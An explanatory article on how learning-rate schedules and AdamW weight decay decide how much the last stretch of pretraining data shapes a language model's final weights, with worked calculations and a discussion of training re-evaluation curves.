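# Learning-rate decay and recency: how much the last data in pretraining shapes a language model's behavior

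## What happens at the end of pretraining

Pretraining is the long first phase of building a language model, in which a neural network learns to predict text from billions or trillions of words of web pages, books, papers and code. Near the end, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, and switch from a broad mixture of documents to a smaller set selected for quality or for a particular skill. Many practitioners believe that data from this last stretch shapes the model more than data from any earlier stretch of the same length. This advantage from coming later is called a recency effect. If they are right, documents meant to teach a model a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, should probably go last.

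### A single training step

In each training step, the model receives a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with one billion weights on 350 billion tokens. These models finished with a loss of about 2.4 on held-out text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 9 percent for the correct token.

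Next comes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and the rate at which a small change would alter the loss. An optimizer turns the gradient into an actual change of the weights. The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, and its rule fits on one line:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ · (uₜ + λ · wₜ)

Here w is the weights, t the step number, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The update direction u is a running average of recent gradients divided by the square root of a running average of their squares, which cancels most of the gradient's scale. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a constant learning rate, the size of AdamW's updates stayed close to 0.2 for long periods and across layers. That figure must be the size of u before multiplying by the learning rate, since the paper's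 learning rates were all 0.002 or less. Because u hardly changes in size, η largely determines the size of each step.

Weight decay, the λ · w term, shrinks every weight slightly at every step. This gradually erases the contribution of old updates, so the current weights are something like a running average of past updates. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, the settings Yano and colleagues used, one step moves a typical weight by about 0.00006 and shrinks it by 0.003 percent. The learning rate multiplies both parts of the rule, so lowering it slows both the arrival of new changes and the fading of old ones.

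### Learning-rate schedules

A schedule sets the learning rate for each training step. Nearly all schedules begin with a short warmup, in which the rate rises from zero to its peak over perhaps one or two thousand steps. They differ in what follows. The cooldown, which many authors call decay or annealing, is the final phase in which the rate falls. According to Yano and colleagues, developers usually end pretraining with the rate between 0 and 10 percent of its peak.

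The table gives the common formulas and their values for a run of T = 100,000 steps with a peak rate p of 3 × 10⁻⁴. WSD (warmup-stable-decay) holds the rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it in a cooldown beginning at step c. The square-root cooldown in the last row follows the formula in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). The values exclude warmup, which would change some of them by a few percent.

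| Schedule | Learning rate at step t | 50% of run | 90% of run | 99% of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | p | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cosine to zero | p · (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cosine to 10% of peak | p · [0.1 + 0.9 · (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2] | 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Linear to zero | p · (1 − t/T) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
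| WSD, linear cooldown over last 10% | p until c, then p · (T − t)/(T − c) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| WSD, linear cooldown over last 20% | same, with c = 80,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| WSD, square-root cooldown over last 20% | p until c, then p · [1 − √((t − c)/(T − c))] | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

A claim about "late data" is hard to interpret without knowing the learning-rate schedule. At step 99,000 of a 100,000-step run, the learning rate is about 400 times higher under WSD with a 10 percent cooldown than under cosine decay to zero. The last tenth of the run accounts for 10 percent of the sum of the learning rates over all steps under a constant rate, about 5 percent under WSD with a 10 percent cooldown, 1 percent under linear decay to zero, and less than 0.2 percent under cosine decay to zero.

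### Where WSD came from

The cosine schedule was the default for several years, but it requires the developer to choose the length of the run in advance. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 36 million weights with cosine schedules of various lengths for *MiniCPM*, a report on small language models from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest. For each length of training, the loss was lowest when the schedule reached its minimum at the last step. A developer who later gets more data or computing time is therefore left with a model whose learning rate has already fallen.

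Hu and colleagues proposed a schedule, which they called WSD, with an explicit high-rate phase followed by an explicit cooldown. (Other groups had independently studied similar schedules, one as early as 2022.) Loss falls slowly while the rate is constant, then steeply during the cooldown, ending at or below the level of a well-tuned cosine run. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a cooldown using 10 percent of the tokens was enough, but one using 2.5 percent was not. The developer can also return to the checkpoint (the saved weights) from just before the cooldown, continue at the constant rate, and cool down again later.

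The cooldown fraction needed seems to depend on the setup. In *IMU-1* (2026), a report on data-efficient small models, a 20 percent cooldown matched cosine at a training loss of 3.125, while a 10 percent cooldown reached only 3.234. The run with no cooldown had a lower loss than that, 3.188, which is hard to reconcile with other results and may be noise.

The main attraction of WSD is that a developer can branch off a finished model at any point in one long constant-rate run. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason to prefer WSD to cosine, and Zhou and colleagues report that mainstream large-scale projects have adopted it for the same reason. Researchers benefit too. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) began cooldowns after 80,000, 120,000 and 170,000 steps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) saved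 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model every 5,000 to 10,000 steps, gave a series of them separate cooldowns of 5 billion tokens each, and put every resulting model through the same later training. With cosine, each of those models would have needed its own run from the beginning.

### The order of stages

Pretraining uses most of the tokens. Midtraining follows, and continues training the base model (the network before anyone has turned it into an assistant) on a smaller, selected data mixture. The term is recent and people use it loosely. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that no standard definition exists and uses a broad one that covers any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with specialized material such as code, mathematics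 or instructions mixed into general pretraining data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues, describes it as several annealing-style phases. MiniCPM's cooldown mixed selected data into the pretraining data, so it would count as midtraining under these definitions, although Hu and colleagues call it the decay stage. Claims about "annealing data", "decay-stage data" and "midtraining data" often concern the same thing.

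Continued pretraining is further training on ordinary documents after the base model's own schedule has ended, and is often done by another organization. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

The learning rate may not fall steadily through this sequence, because a new stage can raise it again. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a linear decay to zero as standard practice in midtraining, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the same pattern. The starting rate varies more. Yano and colleagues say midtraining usually continues the decay from the rate at which pretraining stopped. *ReMiT* (2026) instead starts midtraining at the rate of each model's constant phase, 3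 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model, and lowers it to 10⁻⁷. The recipe in *ArchSpace* (2026) lowers the rate to 10 percent of its peak by the end of pretraining, then gives a second stage on long documents its own warmup, constant phase and decay to zero.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training schedule for a recent family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining for the smaller model, which has 7 billion weights, covered 5.93 trillion tokens, and the learning rate fell from 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ on a modified cosine schedule. Midtraining covered 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, question answering, instructions and reasoning traces. The learning rate started without warmup at 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, about seven times pretraining's final rate, and fell linearly to zero. A third stage covered 50 billion tokens, with many long documents. The learning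 rate warmed up over 200 steps to the same 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ and again fell linearly to zero. The reported batch sizes imply roughly 1.4 million steps of pretraining, 48,000 of midtraining and 12,000 of the long-document stage.

Several earlier studies found that warming the learning rate up again after a cosine schedule causes a drop in performance that takes a lot of compute to recover from. Wen and colleagues saw no similar drop in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights when they returned to a high constant rate after a short WSD cooldown. They suspect that the cosine schedule's long final stretch at a low rate causes the drop, rather than the increase itself.

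Post-training mostly runs at much lower learning rates. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a related model from the Olmo line, lists 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for preference training. Post-training can still involve a lot of training at these low rates. The fine-tuning set for the model's reasoning version had 47.6 billion tokens, nearly half the size of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture.

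### Small steps that seem to matter most

Apart from warmup, the cooldown has the smallest steps in a training schedule. Hu and colleagues measured the largest change in any single weight between checkpoints of their 2.4-billion-weight model and found that it closely tracked the learning rate as it fell. Still, they recommend saving the best data for the cooldown. They ran two cooldowns from the same checkpoint, one on pretraining data alone and one with high-quality documents and fine-tuning examples mixed in, and then fine-tuned both models on 4 billion tokens. The model that had seen the added data in its cooldown scored 52.6 against 40.0 on C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) and 42.3 against 27.7 on GSM8K (grade-school math problems).

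In a smaller model, a plain cooldown followed by 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning gave a C-Eval score of 40.9. Doubling the fine-tuning to 12 billion tokens raised the score only to 41.2, while the version with selected data in its cooldown scored 49.1. On GSM8K, however, the version with selected data scored 31.8, below the 34.2 and 34.4 of the two versions with a plain cooldown. On balance, these results favor putting selected data in the cooldown over saving it all for fine-tuning. They do not show that selected data helps more late in pretraining than early, because no run spread it through the constant phase.

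A low learning rate weakens the effect of late data because each batch can move the weights only a little. But that effect is also better preserved, since few updates remain to overwrite it and weight decay has little time to erase it. In the example run, a batch at step 10,000 is applied at or near the full learning rate, and 90,000 steps follow it. A batch at step 99,000 moves the weights much less, but only 1,000 steps follow it, all of them smaller still.

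There is some evidence that the schedule determines whether the recency of the last data outweighs the low learning rate at which the model sees it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, raised the share of curated data over the last 10 percent of training under two schedules, WSD and cosine. The WSD run with more curated data had the best average benchmark score of the four runs, 38.10, while the cosine run with more curated data scored slightly below the one without it. They conjecture that the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule is too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture. When the last 10 percent of training begins, a cosine schedule that ends at 10 percent of its peak has already fallen to about an eighth of the peak, while WSD is only starting to decay. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also supports the importance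 of the schedule. It reports that, for a set of mathematical web text, a WSD cooldown over the last 10 percent of training made the target data 28.47 times as efficient as lowering the rate across the whole run.

Olmo 3's midtraining learning rate was below the final pretraining rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ only for about the last 14 percent of the stage. For most of midtraining, the selected data therefore had the advantages of both fairly large steps and little base-model training still to come, although post-training followed.

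The statement that late data matters most can also mean three different things:

- The finished model retains late data better, so that it predicts those particular documents well or can recall facts from them.
- Selected data raises benchmark scores more when it comes late.
- Late data has a stronger effect on the model's dispositions.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Li and colleagues ran two 50,000-step cooldowns from the same checkpoint, identical except that one included 7 percent instruction data. With the instruction data, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 43.75 to 51.21, and the GSM8K score more than doubled. But the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell from 63.21 to 57.80. Li and colleagues present the gains as a warning that such data easily inflates benchmark results. A model may improve in this way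 by learning the question-and-answer format, without retaining much from any single document.

To show that late data shapes a model's dispositions more than early data does, an experimenter would have to place the same documents early in one run and late in another, then compare how the two models behave in unfamiliar situations, preferably after post-training. In their late-data comparisons, Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested models on exams, commonsense reasoning, math and code, so their results give developers no direct guidance on where to put documents about honesty.

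## Calculating how much each part of training contributes to the final weights

Late data has less influence on the final weights because steps are small at the end of a run, but fewer later steps remain to reduce that influence. For a model trained with AdamW, a developer can calculate which effect is larger using only the learning rate at each step and the strength of weight decay. A developer can therefore do the calculation before training starts, or for any published model whose report gives those settings.

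### Why the weights are a running average

Start from the AdamW rule and collect the terms that contain the current weights:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ) · wₜ − ηₜ · uₜ

Now write αₜ for the product ηₜλ, and xₜ for −uₜ/λ, which is the update direction with its sign reversed and its size rescaled. Since αₜ · xₜ equals −ηₜ · uₜ, the rule becomes

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ) · wₜ + αₜ · xₜ

This is the standard formula for an exponential moving average. Each step keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old weights (99.997 percent in the example run) and fills the rest with the newest update. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, were the first to describe AdamW this way. (The running averages inside u are much shorter, and separate from this one.)

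Writing out the first two steps, with w₁ as the initial random weights, shows what happens to an old update:

w₂ = (1 − α₁) · w₁ + α₁ · x₁

w₃ = (1 − α₂)(1 − α₁) · w₁ + (1 − α₂) · α₁ · x₁ + α₂ · x₂

Every new step multiplies everything already in the average by 1 − α. After T steps, update i therefore has the coefficient

cᵢ = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

The first factor, ηᵢλ, is the size of the update when it enters the average, which is small when the learning rate is low. The other factors give the fraction of the update that is left at the end of training, which is close to 1 when few steps follow or when their learning rates are low. Wang and Aitchison worked out the case of a constant learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) extends it to rates that change during training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas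 and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent expression as part of a study of how models forget benchmark questions that leak into their training data.

Nobody needs to multiply out 100,000 factors. Call the surviving fraction Pᵢ. Because Pᵢ₋₁ = (1 − αᵢ) · Pᵢ, the coefficient cᵢ equals Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁, and when the coefficients of consecutive steps are added up, everything cancels except the two ends. Each factor 1 − α is also extremely close to e^(−α). The total coefficient of any stretch of training is then

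share = e^(−λR) − e^(−λ(R + L))

where L is the sum of the learning rates over the steps in the stretch, and R is the sum over all the steps that come after it. The shares of all the stretches, plus the share of the initial weights, add up to 1.

The formula assumes that the software multiplies weight decay by the current learning rate, as PyTorch and other major libraries do. Wang and Aitchison note that the original AdamW paper suggested a different form. A developer who uses that form has to put its decay term into the product instead.

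### The AdamW timescale

At a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ, an update that is n steps old keeps a fraction e^(−ηλn) of its original coefficient. It keeps 37 percent after 1/(ηλ) steps and 5 percent after 3/(ηλ) steps. The quantity 1/(ηλ) is the AdamW timescale, roughly the number of recent steps over which the weights average.

A timescale of 30,000 steps is long in a short run and short in a long one, so it helps to divide by the total number of steps:

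τ = 1/(ηλT) = B/(ηλD)

Here T is the number of steps, B the number of tokens in a batch and D the number of tokens in the whole run. A τ of 0.1 means that the weights average over roughly the last tenth of training. When the learning rate varies, researchers usually quote τ at the peak rate, but calculating how much each part of training contributes then requires the whole schedule. The timescale at any one moment is not enough either, because near the end of a decay to zero it becomes enormous, although the final updates still enter with tiny coefficients.

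### A worked example

For example, a run of 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1 has a timescale of 1/(0.0003 × 0.1), or 33,333 steps, ignoring warmup, so τ is about 0.33. We want to calculate how much of the total weight the last tenth of the run supplies.

With a constant learning rate, L for the last 10,000 steps is 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3, and R is 0 because no steps come after them. The share is 1 − e^(−0.3) = 1 − 0.741 = 0.259, about 26 percent.

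With WSD and a linear cooldown over the last tenth of training, the learning rate during the cooldown averages half its peak, so L is 1.5. The cooldown's share is 1 − e^(−0.15) = 1 − 0.861 = 0.139, or about 14 percent. For the tenth before the cooldown, L is 3 and R is 1.5, so its share is e^(−0.15) − e^(−0.45) = 0.861 − 0.638 = 0.223, or about 22 percent.

With linear decay to zero over the whole run, the learning rate is a tenth of its peak when the last tenth of training begins, and it averages a twentieth of its peak over that last tenth. L is therefore only 0.15, and the last tenth's share is 1 − e^(−0.015) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 percent.

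The table gives the same calculation for more schedules. It leaves out seven tenths of training, which account for the rest of the contribution to the final weights. In the last row, the learning rate stays at its peak for 70 percent of the run and then drops in a single step to 1 percent of the peak.

| Schedule | Initial weights | First tenth | Ninth tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.0% | 1.7% | 19.2% | 25.9% |
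| WSD, linear cooldown over last 10% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 13.9% |
| WSD, linear cooldown over last 20% | 6.7% | 2.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Cosine to 10% of peak | 19.2% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Linear to zero | 22.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Cosine to zero | 22.3% | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Sudden drop after 70% | 12.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The initial weights contribute less than their figures suggest, because they are typically a few hundredths in size, whereas x is u divided by 0.1, or about 2 if u is close to 0.2.

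If every step counted equally, the last tenth of training would supply 10 percent of the total. It supplies more than that under a constant rate and under WSD with a short cooldown, but much less under every schedule that lowers the rate across the whole run. Under the sudden drop, the last 30 percent of training supplies less than 1 percent of the total, while the tenth just before the drop supplies 26 percent. The weights therefore hardly change while the model trains on documents placed at the end of such a run.

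Under linear decay to zero, the coefficients are largest in the middle of the run. When a fraction r of the run remains, the coefficient is proportional to r · e^(−r²/2τ), which peaks at r = √τ if τ is below 1. In the example, the peak comes with 58 percent of the run remaining. The peak is very flat, and the tenth of the run with the largest share supplies only 10.5 percent of the final weights.

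In the example run, the last tenth of training has over four times as much weight under WSD as under cosine decay to 10 percent of the peak. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that more curated data in the last 10 percent of training helped under WSD but not under cosine. Their settings would give different numbers, but the last tenth would probably still have more weight under WSD.

Keeping the learning rate constant makes the last data count more, but it produces a worse model. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues trained models of 610 million weights on 20 tokens per weight and compared schedules, using the best peak rate they tried for each. The loss on held-out text was 2.711 with a constant rate, 2.590 with cosine decay to 10 percent and 2.571 with linear decay to zero. They argue that random variation between batches mainly limits progress late in training. A falling learning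 rate spreads the running average over more updates, so more of this variation cancels out. So when a constant rate gives the last batches extra influence, part of that influence comes from their noise.

### Weight decay, batch size and length of run

The next table gives the share contributed by the last tenth of the run when one setting of the example changes at a time. The number of tokens stays the same when the batch size changes, so a larger batch means fewer steps.

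| Change to the example | τ | Constant | WSD, 10% cooldown | Linear to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.01 | 3.3 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Batch size doubled (50,000 steps) | 0.67 | 13.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| None | 0.33 | 25.9% | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| Weight decay 0.2, or batch size halved, or run twice as long | 0.17 | 45.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| Weight decay 1.0, or run ten times as long | 0.033 | 95.0% | 77.7% | 13.9% |

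A shorter τ makes the end of the run contribute more to the final weights. Raising the peak learning rate shortens τ, so the effect of a larger batch depends on what else the developer changes. Many developers raise the learning rate along with the batch size, and if they raise it in proportion, τ doesn't change.

In the first row, weight decay is so low that most of the total (74 percent under a constant rate) still belongs to the initial weights. Among the updates alone, the last tenth has 11.4, 6.0 and 1.1 percent under the three schedules, close to its 10, 5 and 1 percent shares of the summed learning rates. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) shows that, in general, the coefficients take on the shape of the learning-rate schedule as weight decay goes to zero. The same applies to any weights that a developer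 exempts from weight decay, often those in the normalization layers, because old updates to them never fade through decay.

When the amount of selected data is fixed, it is more useful to calculate its share over a fixed number of steps than over a tenth of the run. If the data fills the last 10,000 steps, its share under a constant rate is 26 percent whether the run lasts 100,000 steps or a million, because only those last steps matter. With WSD and a cooldown of 10,000 steps, its share is 14 percent in both runs. Under linear decay to zero, its share falls from 1.5 percent in the shorter run to 0.15 percent in the longer one, because the same number of steps now covers only the last hundredth of the schedule, where the learning rate is ten times lower. A figure from a small experiment can therefore be badly wrong for a long run, even when the data, the number of late steps and the type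 of schedule are the same.

Developers may also change weight decay as they scale up. Wang and Aitchison trained a 124-million-weight language model on a quarter, a half and all of a web-text dataset, for about four passes each. The best weight decay fell as the dataset grew, while the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. They found the same pattern in image classifiers. A developer who follows their rule keeps each part of the run's share of the final weights roughly constant as the run gets longer. One who leaves weight decay at 0.1, the usual value in language models, gives the end of a longer run a larger share. More recent work that Bergsma and colleagues cite suggests that the best τ shrinks slightly as a model trains on more tokens per weight. If so, the final weights of well-tuned long runs should depend somewhat more on recent data.

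Model size affects the timescale mostly through the learning rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Meta's model with 8 billion weights and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the one with 405 billion. With a weight decay of 0.1, the timescale is 33,000 steps for the smaller model and 125,000 for the larger.

### Two published recipes

The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained for about 48,000 steps in midtraining and then 12,000 on long documents. In each stage, the learning rate fell linearly from 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ to zero. Assuming a weight decay of 0.1, λL is 0.497 for midtraining and 0.124 for the long-document stage. The long-document stage therefore accounts for 1 − e^(−0.124), or 12 percent, of the total. Midtraining accounts for e^(−0.124) − e^(−0.621), or 35 percent, although it used less than 2 percent of the tokens.

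Midtraining's late position explains only part of this share. The 48,000 steps of pretraining just before it, at a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, account for only about 7 percent. Midtraining's share is nearly five times as large, mainly because the developers raised the learning rate again before it started. Smaller batches also help, because they give the selected data more steps per token. If the developers had let the rate continue down from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, the same documents would have contributed much less to the final weights.

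For Llama 3, Meta tested whether adding the training set of GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, during the final lowering of the learning rate would raise scores on the benchmark's held-out problems. Performance improved by 24.0 percent for the 8-billion-weight model, but the improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-weight model. Meta interpreted this to mean that the larger model already reasons well enough from a few examples in its prompt and does not need practice on problems from the same source.

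Bergsma and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the 405B model gained nothing from the math problems because it barely trained on them. Its learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero over the last 40 million tokens, which is about three steps at 16 million tokens per batch. The learning rates for those steps sum to roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. With a weight decay of 0.1, the steps contribute about one part in eight million of the final weights, around 1/25 of what three steps out of a million would contribute if all steps counted equally.

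The calculation is correct, but it may not apply to the test Meta ran. Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data for the real final phase, so the GSM8K test must have been a separate run. The passage reporting it gives neither the learning rate nor the number of tokens. In another experiment, meant to judge the value of new datasets, Meta lowered the learning rate of a half-trained 8B model to zero over 40 billion tokens, a thousand times as many as in the 405B model's last phase. If the GSM8K test on the large model was similar, Bergsma and colleagues' explanation may be wrong and Meta's may be right. Still, the calculation is a good reason to doubt any claim that the last 40 million tokens shaped Llama 3 405B, whatever those tokens contained.

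Bordt and colleagues applied the formula to the start of such runs. In OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo line, the updates from the first 40 percent of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. In Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, the same was true of roughly the first 10 percent. In their own 124-million-weight model, which trained for a much shorter time, even the initial weights still contributed visibly to the final weights. They conclude that many large models have probably forgotten the data from the beginning of training.

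### What the coefficients leave out

The data in a stretch with a 14 percent share may account for more or less than 14 percent of the model's behavior. Updates are vectors, so a thousand in similar directions add up, while a thousand in random directions mostly cancel, even though the coefficients are the same in both cases. Each coefficient also applies to a whole update. If documents about honesty make up 2 percent of each batch, the formula doesn't show how much of the update comes from them. It may be more than 2 percent if the model predicts them badly, or almost nothing if it already predicts them well.

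Each update depends on more than one batch, because u averages over recent gradients. Each new gradient commonly makes up a tenth of that average, so a batch acts mostly over the ten or twenty steps after the model sees it. This hardly matters over thousands of steps, but in a phase of three steps, most of each update would come from batches seen before the phase began.

The coefficients do not determine the model's quality either. In one comparison in *Straight to Zero*, decay to 10 percent of the peak learning rate spread the coefficients more evenly than WSD did at the same peak rate, which should have averaged out more noise. WSD still had the lower loss at every peak rate tested. Bergsma and colleagues infer that bringing the learning rate close to zero has a benefit apart from how it weights past updates.

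Old updates also lose their effect as the weights move, even where their coefficients are still large. An update at step 100 lowered the loss on its batch given the weights at that step. The final weights still include part of that update, but because the weights have since moved, the same change may now raise the loss on that batch. Bergsma and colleagues analyze this in a simplified model in which the loss around the current weights is quadratic. If the minimum of each batch's loss stayed in place, the batch with the largest coefficient would end up with the lowest loss. When the minima move, an update with a large coefficient may do little to lower the final loss on its batch. When they compared the coefficients with training re-evaluation curves (the finished model's loss on each batch it trained on), the coefficients overstated how well the model retained early batches. Later batches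 therefore probably have a larger share of the influence than the tables above suggest.

Experiments by Bordt and colleagues are consistent with this. After the 124-million-weight model had trained on a set of benchmark questions 144 times, they continued training it on other text with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay made the model forget the questions sooner. In all four runs, its advantage on those questions shrank faster than P, the surviving fraction of the updates from training on them. The model also forgot the questions without weight decay, so decay is only one cause of forgetting. P seems to be an upper limit on how much the model retains, at least for benchmark questions. Bordt and colleagues warn against extending the result to other kinds of content, and they did not test dispositions.

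Early data can matter more than its coefficient suggests. The formula treats the updates as fixed, but the model computes each gradient at weights that all the earlier data helped to produce. Bordt and colleagues point out that data can therefore keep influencing the final model through its effect on later updates, even after its own updates have decayed to nothing. This influence seems to be negligible for a single benchmark question, since their model eventually did no better on questions it had been trained on than on new ones. It might be different for a disposition, because if early documents change how a model processes much of the later data, later updates could keep reinforcing the disposition, although they could just as well wear it away.

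## Measuring which training data the finished model retains

The coefficients describe the weights, but a model can lose what it learned from a batch faster than the batch's coefficient shrinks. A developer can measure retention directly by running the finished model over its training data. If late data had a stronger effect, the model should predict late batches better than early batches of the same kind. Bergsma and colleagues call the result a training re-evaluation curve (TREC).

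### Building the curve

To build a TREC, train a model on batches drawn at random from one fixed mixture of documents, and keep a record of their order. When training ends, freeze the weights and compute the loss on each batch again. The curve plots these losses against the step at which the model saw each batch:

TREC(t) = L(Bₜ; w_T)

Here Bₜ is the batch from step t, w_T is the final weights and L is the loss. Bergsma and colleagues typically average over about 100 neighboring steps to reduce noise, since some batches contain easier text than others.

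For a TREC to measure retention, the data mixture has to stay fixed throughout the run. If code filled the last tenth, the loss there might be lower only because code is easier to predict than web pages. This is a problem for real runs with a midtraining stage, which changes the mixture. One remedy is to hold out some documents from each source and compare the model's loss on them with its loss on training documents from the same source.

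Re-evaluation requires computing only the loss, not gradients, so a full curve takes about a third as much compute as the training run. A developer could avoid most of that compute by re-evaluating a sample of the batches. Bergsma and colleagues re-evaluated all of them and do not establish how small a sample would be enough.

An ordinary training curve also shows the loss on each batch, but it uses the weights the model had just before it learned from that batch. The two curves can move in opposite directions. In one experiment, a model with 610 million weights trained with a sudden drop in the learning rate after 70 percent of the run. After the drop, its training loss fell quickly because the model was getting better at predicting text in general. Its TREC, which had reached its lowest point before the drop, rose because the model was retaining less of each new batch.

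The finished model's loss on early batches is about the same as its loss on text it has never seen, and the TREC has a valley somewhere later in the run. The curve would be flat if the model retained all its data equally well.

### What determines where the valley is

Bergsma and colleagues computed 578 curves for different optimizer settings and trained another 41 models to test where selected data should go. The models had 111 million to 3.9 billion weights and trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per weight. About 80 percent had either 111 or 610 million weights, and only three had 3.3 billion, so there is much less evidence for the larger models.

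For a given learning-rate schedule, the curve's shape depends mainly on τ, the AdamW timescale as a fraction of the run. Bergsma and colleagues varied the batch size, peak learning rate and weight decay separately in models with 610 million weights, each time moving τ from 0.026 to 0.421. Curves with the same τ had very similar shapes, whichever setting was varied. With a longer timescale, the valley came earlier and was wider. The total drop in loss, added up over the whole run, stayed about the same, so a short timescale gives a narrow, deep valley near the end.

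The curves also largely matched across five models ranging from 111 million to 3.3 billion weights, although the largest took about 1,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per weight, with τ between 0.21 and 0.33. A developer can therefore estimate the curve of a large run by re-evaluating a small model trained with the same schedule, τ and number of tokens per weight.

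The number of tokens per weight mostly affects the valley's depth. When Bergsma and colleagues trained the smallest model on 64 times as much data at the same τ, the valley became shallower and moved slightly later. Olmo 3's smaller model saw about 850 tokens per weight in pretraining, so a document's position probably affects how well the model retains it, but less than the experiments at 20 tokens per weight suggest. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network. As the number of experts in a small model rose from 1 to 32, each expert saw a smaller share of the tokens, and the valley instead became deeper and moved earlier.

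Very large batches weaken the pattern. At a fixed τ, the curves had similar shapes for batches of up to about 2,000 sequences, but the shape clearly changed at 8,064. In a batch that large, each document has less influence on the update, which depends more on what the documents have in common. The momentum settings, which control the short running averages inside each update, hardly affected the shape, even with momentum turned off.

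Another comparison used two models, one trained with WSD and the other with a learning rate that rose and fell several times. Both used the same learning rates over the last fifth of training, and their curves matched there after a brief transition. The earlier schedule seems to matter little for how well a model retains late data, provided that the total amount of training is similar.

### Predicting the curve before training

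The coefficients from the previous section overstate how well a model retains early data. Bergsma and colleagues correct for this with one extra factor:

predicted TREC(t) = 1 − c(t)^p · t^m

Here t is the fraction of training completed, and c(t) is the coefficient at that point, rescaled to a maximum of 1. A prediction near 1 means the model does about as well on the batch as on unseen text, and lower values mean better retention.

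The exponent p controls how strongly differences in the coefficients appear in the curve. Bergsma and colleagues set it to 0.5 because other values made little difference. This takes the square root of each coefficient, so a batch with a quarter of the largest coefficient counts half as much as the batch with the largest.

The exponent m controls how heavily the formula discounts early data. With m = 1, a batch from the middle of the run counts half as much as its coefficient alone would suggest, and with m = 5 it counts 3 percent as much. The discount is meant to capture how far the weights have moved since the update. The best m is larger when the model trains on more tokens per weight and when τ is shorter:

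m = C · (tokens per weight)^a · τ^b

Bergsma and colleagues fitted C, a and b on models with 111 million weights, then used them to predict the curves of larger models. In the table of results, R² is the share of the variation in the best m that the fitted rule explains, and the correlation is between the predicted and measured curves.

| Model size | R² for m | Correlation of predicted and measured curves |
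|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| 266 million | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| 610 million | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 89.0% | 98.7% |
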